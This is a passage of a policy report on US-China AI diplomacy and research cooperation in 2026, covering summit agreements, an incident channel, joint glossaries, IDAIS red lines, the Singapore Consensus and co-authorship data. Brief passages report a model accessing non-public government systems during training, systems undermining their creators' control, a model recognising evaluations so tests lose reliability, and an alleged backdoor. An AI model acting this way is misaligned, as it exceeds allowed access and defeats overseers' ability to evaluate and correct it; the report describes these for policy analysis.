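The two clauses on AI match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange. The difference in dates could have mattered, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording, "by November", but not the Chinese wording, "in November".

The two governments' accounts also differ on whether they agreed on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list does not include this agreement. The discrepancy does not seem to have harmed the dialogue.

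Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning.

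OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Bessent later described the channel as a way to report a serious incident involving a country's own models. On that description, the United States might have had to tell China about this incident, if "serious" covers a breach without known victims. It probably would not have had to under the narrower American proposal made before the summit, because the incident hardly threatened either country's national security.

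Officials on both sides have since described the dialogue in ways that go beyond the shared text. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added testing methods and human judgement to the agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the Chinese summary of the agreement lists neither topic.

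Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The White House had accepted talks with China but still opposed multilateral rules.

The Chinese and American armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum, which Xinhua reports separately from the eight points, is not specifically about AI, but it could matter if an AI failure set off a military alarm. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

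### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

AsiaOne reports that Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The difference would matter for an air defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. A rule about any military decision would cover each shot, while a rule about major operations probably would not.

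The Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control. Biden and Xi spoke of human "control", whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", and a person can be involved in a decision without having the power to stop it. A published joint text could clarify both the agreement's scope and the human role it requires, but Bessent's remarks in a television interview are a weak basis for judging what China has accepted.

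There is no public evidence that the dialogue session promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. After the summit, Bessent described what the presidents had agreed but did not mention a meeting of delegations. Neither government had announced such a meeting by 5 December.

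The delegations may have met in private, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Otherwise, the governments missed the first deadline they set for their new dialogue. They also have not announced that the incident channel is working.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They plan to discuss trade, and AsiaOne's report mentions tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Stan reports that the United States, this year's host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from a conversation between the two presidents than from a declaration by all the members.

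### Global rules, chips and distillation

In Shenzhen Trump also repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI, and the two governments were no closer on the subject than they had been in Paris. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The two governments were also building rival groups of countries. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. The United States can evidently work with many countries at once when it chooses the members and the subject.

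Hostile measures increased again after the two governments had agreed to talk. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had built models like it by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. China's national vulnerability database reported finding a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

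On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

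The American government published this accusation 12 days before the New York talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said few Chinese orders had come in. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) includes the chip restrictions among the disputes the presidents left unresolved.

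Xiao had asked both governments in early September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did not follow this advice in November, but Xi still met Trump. In July 2024, by contrast, Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its response in 2026 suggests that the two governments can now discuss AI risk during a dispute over chips. But both summits also covered tariffs and trade, which gave Beijing other reasons to attend, so a dialogue session devoted to AI alone would be a better test.

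Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Each part of the policy break stood as follows in mid-2025 and in December 2026.

| Part of the break | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deregulation at home | Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, and developers no longer had to report their largest training runs or safety tests under it | Partly reversed: the June 2026 order and memorandum promote security and model evaluation, but Trump is reluctant to add guardrails |
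| Refusal of multilateral rules | The United States had declined to sign the Paris statement | Unchanged: Trump rejected global regulation in Shenzhen, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI |
| Silence between the two governments | No official talks on AI risk since Geneva in May 2024 | Ended: the governments held talks in September and agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but have announced no November session |
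| Hostile measures | Chip controls remained in force, and the Entity List had grown to include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tighter after a partial easing: new chip restrictions and the distillation advisory, alongside a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 |

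## What joint research and unofficial dialogues have produced

American and Chinese researchers have produced shared definitions, warnings and research agendas on AI, but almost no joint experiments. Some of this work is bilateral, but much of it also involves scientists from Canada, Britain, Singapore and elsewhere.

### Shared words

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began in October 2019. The participants have met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. According to a Brookings transcript (2025), they noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so neither side could be sure what the other meant. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they compared the definitions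 that agencies of their two governments had published, rather than trying to agree on a single definition of each term.

Each team wrote its own glossary. The American team's is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese team's is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The Chinese working group had 14 members, including two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs, and two retired senior colonels.

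In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, this time about AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The teams added "loss of control" in January 2026.

On autonomous weapons, the American team quoted a 2023 Pentagon directive, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can override it. The Chinese team quoted a paper that China submitted to United Nations arms talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways humans cannot predict.

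A weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable. A drone that chooses its own targets but that its operator can recall is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not unacceptable under the Chinese one because somebody can stop it. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban on the Chinese category would prohibit very little. If a Chinese diplomat supported such a ban, an American negotiator who knew only the Pentagon's definition would badly overestimate the offer. The Chinese entry also includes an argument that general prohibitions might weaken a country's legitimate defences, so it is partly a negotiating position.

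**Meaningful human control.** This term is relevant to the human involvement in military decisions that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026. The American team took its definition from a paper by the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, to know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and to be properly trained. The weapon must also have been designed and tested for control. The Chinese team noted that the term is not official military language and understood it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

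An air defence battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles might pass the American test if a trained officer knowingly switched it on, but it would probably fail the Chinese test because nobody confirms each shot. The Pentagon's rule, quoted in the American glossary, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So two officials could both promise human involvement in military decisions and still disagree about whether the battery was allowed.

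The American team defines **loss of control** as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the Chinese premier of the same name), wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he based his on China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Under his definition, humans lose control when they cannot effectively oversee the system and intervene, or when it fails to operate as they intended.

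The second condition makes the Chinese term much broader, since an ordinary malfunction could satisfy it. The entry also includes cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would usually call that misuse, because the system is doing what its user wants. If the new incident channel required a warning after any "loss of control", China might expect warnings about events that the United States did not think it had to report.

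Li Qiang also suggests judging whether a state controls an AI system by adapting two tests that international lawyers use for armed groups. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays, trains or arms the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. This second test is stricter and would be hard to apply to AI agents, which people use because they can choose many of their own steps without orders.

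The teams have kept working on this term. The terminology of loss of control was one of the main subjects of their fourteenth meeting, which more than 40 people attended in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

#### Is the glossary more precise than official usage?

In his China Focus essay, Yaqi Li calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terminology. He says it defines terms such as "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" better than either government does. But neither term has an entry in the American glossary or the 2024 Chinese one. The closest phrase is "contextual autonomous capability", which appears in the American entry on intelligent weapons and comes from a 2008 NIST document.

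Li's general claim does not hold for most of the other entries either. The American team copied many definitions, including those of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, word for word from government publications, so these definitions cannot be more precise than official usage. The Chinese team also relied on national standards, official white papers and military dictionaries.

The risk terms added since 2025 support Li better. The Brookings glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's people, or immediately put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use. An existential risk would do the same on a world scale. These thresholds are unusually exact, but the existential one is odd, since most people who write about existential risk mean human extinction or something close to it. The entry on loss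 of control has no threshold.

The glossaries are therefore useful mainly because they let readers compare American and Chinese definitions. An official could find the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon without help from Brookings, but would have to know where to look for the Chinese one, and comparing the two shows how far apart they are.

### Shared warnings

The best-known joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum runs. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Berggruen Institute, a funder of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, partnered with the forum on the Venice session, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).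 Li names Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, among the main donors to such unofficial dialogues.

Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin from Tsinghua, Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, helped write the first statement, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Scientists from both sides have held five sessions.

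| Session | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that AI systems should not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good, with plans for emergencies and independent checks |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
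| London | By May 2026 | Misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |

#### The Beijing red lines

The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
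- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the one against deception. For example, a laboratory can only find out whether a model can help make a chemical weapon by testing it, and the test is worthless if the model can hide that ability.

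This session had more official contact than most Track 2 meetings. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese company 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials were enthusiastic.

The red lines name particular dangers, which makes them more specific than most international statements on AI. But they depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and the statement gives no number or test for any of them. This vagueness mattered just over two years later, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reported that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons, and that attackers had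 used an Anthropic model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. People can read the statement correctly and still disagree about whether AI systems have already crossed two of the lines. The paper's list of research subjects still included clear red lines that can be put into practice.

#### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai session ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan during the meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as leading participants. The Chinese hosts were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao also works.

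In Shanghai the scientists warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, whereas in Beijing they had treated deception mostly as something to prevent. They asked developers to test their models, let outsiders test them too, and make a convincing case that a model is safe before deploying it. They asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines and set up a body to coordinate their national safety authorities. They also asked funders to pay for research on systems that are safe by design and on quicker ways to detect deception.

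The request for outside testing faces the same problem as the Beijing statement, and there is now better evidence of how serious it is. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developers' intentions. A safety case based on such tests would be weak regardless of who ran them.

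In London the scientists focused on people misusing AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* summarises their warning that societies are unprepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks and that biological misuse will soon follow. The signatories asked for better protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on frontier models and more capacity to test them. These requests demand less of developers than the ones made in Shanghai, and they are closer to what governments already say they want, since both Washington and Beijing worry about criminals and terrorists using AI.

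#### The essays on non-state actors

In 2026, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue produced four essays, each by a single author, warning that criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI. Kyle Chan wrote the first essay. Another American, Michael O'Hanlon, and two Chinese members of the dialogue, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, wrote replies.

Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three proposals:

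- The two countries could set common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in the fields of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise an attacker can simply use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.
- They could exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what they asked the models and what the models replied.
- They could set up emergency hotlines. An attacker might disguise an attack on one country so that it seemed to come from the other, and officials would need a quick way to find out the truth.

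In their replies, all three participants accept that the danger is real and that the two countries should cooperate. Qi wants them to begin with small, separate projects and to avoid restrictions that would hold back poorer countries. Zheng doubts that an agreement between two countries is enough. He argues that the nuclear non-proliferation system worked partly because governments could control a few critical materials, whereas AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He therefore wants any understanding between China and the United States to lead to a wider one through the United Nations. O'Hanlon also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories are harder to spot than nuclear plants. He doubts that safety measures can succeed while the major powers are using the technology against each other, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to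 find a settlement.

Chan's proposals are practical enough for an official to start work on, but they leave out the difficult details. He does not say which answers a model should refuse to give, or which agency would receive the names of suspects. Because the signatures are separate, no Chinese participant has endorsed the exact wording of any proposal.

In March 2026, Tsinghua published a longer collection in Chinese, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the Munich meeting with Brookings and on a separate dialogue with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. All six essays are by Chinese scholars, and they include pieces by Qi and Zheng with nearly the same titles as their English ones. The collection does not include Chan's or O'Hanlon's essays.

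Another Track 2 group does agree on common texts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened former officials and experts in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, the week of the trade truce in Busan. According to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025), they discussed chips, AI and mobile networks, and drew up recommendations for both governments. AI was only one item on a digital economy agenda.

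#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of scientific evidence chaired by Bengio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback.

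China is among the countries listed in the report (Bengio 2026). The American government backed the first edition but not the second, Time magazine reported in February 2026. The panel endorses no policy, so joining would not have committed the United States to any rule. This makes the refusal more telling than the one in Paris a year earlier, when the government declined to sign a political statement.

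Researchers in both countries have used the report anyway. At a seminar on it in Washington, Stephen Casper of Harvard said that developers had "a pretty rich toolkit" for making closed models safe, according to China Daily. For open models, he thought the main obstacles were in how people manage and govern the risks. In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian cited the report to argue that the two governments should talk about cyberattacks and biological risks.

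Unlike the IDAIS statements, a review like this has to support each warning with evidence and show where experts disagree. Government officials can therefore check more of its content, although it calls for less action from them.

### Shared research agendas

The main shared research agenda is the *Singapore Consensus*, which has two editions. The committee of eight that drafted the first included Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from Tsinghua, Bengio, and three professors at American universities, including Russell. The committee combined proposals from the first *International AI Safety Report* with research plans from companies, governments and academics. It sent the draft to the more than 100 people from 11 countries who attended a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore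 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*).

The first edition divides the field into three parts. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers how engineers specify, build and check a system so that people can trust it. Control covers how people monitor a system and intervene once it is in use.

Singapore convened a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump left Beijing. Participants came from 13 countries, and the new edition appeared in July. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, helped run the process with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

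Chinese institutions played a larger part in the second edition. They supplied five of the 14 members of the steering committee, up from two of eight in 2025, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers. The contributors included two people from CAICT and staff of both Chinese companies (Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group) and American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta). The companies' involvement matters because they have the models and computers that much of the proposed research would need.

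The contributor lists for both editions include people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office, but nobody from NIST or CAISI, the American government's testing centre. The first conference took place before the administration renamed the centre, so the later hostility to the word "safety" cannot fully explain the centre's absence.

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth part of the agenda because incidents had increased and prevention alone was evidently not enough. Resilience includes repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also added a companion report on AI agents. Its ten principles include limiting an agent's access to what it needs for its task and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

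The agenda sets out specific scientific problems. For open-weight models, for example, it calls for deliberately retraining a model for harmful purposes before its release to see how dangerous it becomes. It also calls for ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that it is hard to teach again. Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials often present them as a security threat. The agenda, which Alibaba staff and American safety researchers both worked on, treats them as a technical problem that every country shares.

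However, it assigns no project to a laboratory and sets no budget or deadline. It also covers only technical research, not research on AI policy, which probably made agreement easier because the participants did not have to discuss export controls or the role of the United Nations. Contributors to the first edition spoke only for themselves, so their participation does not commit their employers to spend anything.

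Smaller joint projects deal with the policy questions that the *Singapore Consensus* leaves out. In August 2024, Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, on how experts from many countries should review the evidence on those risks. In March 2025 they published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with a research group at Oxford. People can benefit from a public good without paying for it or leaving less for others, so each country is tempted to let the others provide it. The scientists in Venice had described AI safety this way six months earlier, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

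At a more modest event, a workshop at Fudan University on 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared regulation and discussed international coordination. Li presents the workshop as a sign that research cooperation was growing. His source is an account by the Fudan Development Institute, where he has held research posts, and he mentions no paper or statement that came out of the workshop. On that evidence, it was an exchange of views that may lead to joint research later.

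### Shared experiments

None of the dialogues or agendas above has led American and Chinese institutions to test an AI model together and publish the results. Individual academics from the two countries do write technical safety papers together, as Bucknall and colleagues found, but they arrange this among themselves. Among the organised projects, the companion report on agents comes closest to joint testing. Developers described their own safety practices for the report, which could compare those descriptions but included no tests of which practices worked.

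Writing a glossary or a statement takes little more than informed people and time to talk. An experiment also requires a model, computing power and an agreement on what to do with the results, which might show an attacker which methods work. Open-weight models remove part of the difficulty, because an American and a Chinese laboratory could each download the same model, run the retraining test that the *Singapore Consensus* recommends, and compare measurements without sharing private code. They would still have to decide how much to publish.

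Even people who favour closer cooperation usually ask for less than this. Qi suggests the two countries start with limited technical exchanges and discussions of hypothetical scenarios. Xiao, in the Tsinghua CISS collection, asks for "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing", in which experts would discuss tests that each country could keep running on its own.

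## Whether research ties survived: what the figures show

Research ties can survive in several senses. People from the two countries may keep meeting, and the same people may stay involved. They may publish at least as many joint papers as before, or joint papers may keep their share of all papers as the field grows. The work may also remain as substantive as before. One can happen without the others. For example, members of a dialogue can keep meeting on schedule when they have nothing more to write, and the number of joint papers can grow while their share of the field shrinks.

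Yaqi Li writes in his China Focus essay that cooperation on AI governance research "did not collapse; it intensified" under the second Trump administration. He supports this with meetings, institutions and joint texts, but gives no publication figures. He also counts the main dialogues from the year they began, so his totals combine the Biden years with the period after January 2025. He would have to compare the two periods to show that cooperation intensified.

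### Meetings

Concordia AI keeps a database of unofficial dialogues. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about the safety and governance of frontier AI. The United States and China alone held more than 40 dialogues on all subjects. By September 2026, Concordia AI had counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel.

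The rise from eight to 12 seems to support Li, but the two totals may not cover the same kinds of meeting, since only the earlier one explicitly includes Track 1.5. Neither total comes with yearly figures, so some of the new dialogues may date from the last eight months of the Biden administration. The number was already growing by then. Concordia AI reported an increase for 2023, and *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), published on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, described an increase since the Bletchley summit.

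Concordia AI also appears to count series rather than meetings, because it treats IDAIS, which had met twice by then, as one dialogue. A series that meets every few months therefore adds no more to the total than one that met once. The total includes dialogues between China and European countries, even if no American attends. It is also a poor measure of substance. Concordia AI found that most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from industry. Some of these dialogues may produce no joint work, which would make them unofficial contact rather than research cooperation.

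The dates of individual series allow a better comparison. IDAIS held three sessions in the 12 months from October 2023 to September 2024, but only two in the next 20 months. The scientists met less often after the change of US government, but politics may not be the reason. The Safe AI Forum became independent in late 2024, and that alone could have delayed the next session.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, by contrast, became more frequent. Li counts 12 rounds, but he cites documents from 2024, and Tsinghua CISS counted 14 by June 2026. The first nine rounds took more than four years, from October 2019 to February 2024, and the next five took two years, so the rate rose from slightly less than two rounds a year to two and a half. Among the meetings, this increase is the best numerical support for Li, but the pandemic slowed the earlier rounds, and almost half of the faster period fell under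 Biden. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, reported on an event the dialogue held at Brookings on 10 January 2025, shortly before the change of government.

Other unofficial talks appear to have continued at roughly their earlier pace. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its 15th annual security dialogue with Chinese experts in Guizhou in October 2025. That same month, its dialogue on the digital economy, which had last met in October 2024, produced recommendations on AI.

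### Joint papers at NeurIPS

WIRED published the most recent count of joint papers in January 2026. It covers NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, and counts every paper with authors from institutions in both countries. WIRED found 134 joint papers among 4,497 in 2024 (2.98%) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.67%).

The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell. Keeping the previous year's share would have taken about 158 joint papers in 2025. The number can be cited as evidence of growing cooperation and the share as evidence of decline, but both changes are small. If every paper had the same chance of being a joint one in both years, luck alone would produce a difference in shares at least this large about one time in three. The count rules out a collapse, but it is consistent with a slight decline, no change or a slight increase in the underlying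 rate.

The count also comes too early to measure the effect of Trump's return. Authors submit papers to NeurIPS in May for the December conference, so they submitted the 2025 papers less than four months after his inauguration, and most of the teams had probably formed before it. If fewer Americans and Chinese began working together in 2025, the drop would appear mainly in papers from 2026 onward. A dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS will make the 2026 count harder to interpret.

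WIRED's analysis also found that researchers in each country use the other's models. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 of the papers from Chinese institutions, and that more than 60 papers by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models. Using a model from the other country makes researchers depend on work done there without requiring them to cooperate with anyone there, so they could go on using it if co-authorship stopped.

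### Larger studies and what they measure

The larger studies cover more papers and years than WIRED did, but most end before January 2025. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, covers critical technologies. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) maps AI research as a network of countries, as does a paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in the journal *Science and Public Policy*. A team at the publisher Springer Nature counted articles by Chinese scientists in all fields, and Scientific American reported the results in *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*.

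| Study | Papers | Years | After January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 9,787 papers at NeurIPS | 2024 and 2025 | The first four months |
| ASPI | More than 7 million on 74 technologies, from the Web of Science database | 2005 to 2024 | No |
| Gallo and colleagues | Almost 2 million on AI, from the open database OpenAlex | 1990 to 2021 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million on AI, from Web of Science | 2000 to 2025 | Yes, but within a phase that starts in 2022 |
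| Springer Nature's team | International articles in all fields, from Web of Science | 2013 to 2023 | No |
| Bucknall and colleagues | AI safety papers with American authors | Up to 2022 | No |

The growth of Chinese science complicates all of these studies. By ASPI's count, China's share of the world's research on critical technologies rose from 13% in 2005 to almost 40%. Chinese scientists now have many more potential partners at home, so joint papers with Americans can become a smaller part of their work even if no partnership ends.

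ASPI corrects for this with a measure it calls collaboration intensity. It first gives each paper a weight, which is higher when Americans and Chinese make up more of the authors and lower when people from other countries take part. It then adds up the weights for a year and divides by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output:

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

Here C is the weighted collaboration between the two countries, and R₁ and R₂ are their outputs. Suppose that Chinese output doubles, American output stays the same and joint work grows by 20%. Joint work then falls by 40% as a share of Chinese output and rises by 20% as a share of American output, while its intensity falls by about 15%. All of these figures would be correct, but a writer could use each to support a different conclusion.

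Even before this correction, collaboration between the United States and China on critical technologies peaked in 2019. After the correction, ASPI found that the intensity of collaboration was drifting back to its 2005 level. In 2016 almost half of China's international collaborations included American scientists. That share has since fallen to just over a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

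ASPI attributes this decline partly to Western research security policies, which it has long supported. The timing fits, since the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. But the pandemic began just after the 2019 peak. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who led the 2026 network study, said in the Scientific American article that the pandemic had made an existing decline worse.

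In the Springer Nature figures, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell after 2018, but their number probably rose. In 2018 Chinese scientists wrote 26.6% of their papers, about 110,000, with foreign colleagues. The article puts the drop in this share by 2023 at 7.2%, presumably meaning percentage points. China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 by then, so about 147,000 papers would have had foreign co-authors. The loss of American co-authors accounted for most of the fall in share. The proportion of Chinese papers with American co-authors peaked in 2017 and then fell more than the proportion with co-authors from any other country in the analysis.

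### AI compared with other fields

Research cooperation between the two countries seems to have held up longer in AI than in science as a whole. Japanese government analysts found that the total number of joint American and Chinese papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, reportedly the first drop in 28 years. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory presented AI as an exception.

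Gallo and colleagues also found that the number of joint AI papers increased between 2000 and 2021, but they argue that the raw number is misleading because it ignores how much each country collaborates overall. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but papers with France made up only about 5% of Italy's international collaborations, compared with almost 15% of Tunisia's.

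To allow for such differences, the team compared the real network for each year with randomised ones. In the randomised networks each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers, but its partners are otherwise a matter of chance. The strength of a tie is then

z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

and the team calls a tie significant if z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17. They did not have one with each other. Their joint papers had increased more slowly than the model predicted, the shortfall had widened since 2000, and the same was true of how often they cited each other. Two other ways of randomising the network gave similar results.

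Americans and Chinese can work together often and still show a shortfall of this kind, because both countries produce so much international research that the expected number is very high. Distance or language might keep them below it even if their governments were on good terms. The widening of the gap is more informative, because it means that researchers in both countries added partners elsewhere faster than they added each other. British and German researchers moved towards the United States and away from China. Those in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, so some ideas may still pass between American and Chinese researchers through colleagues in these countries.

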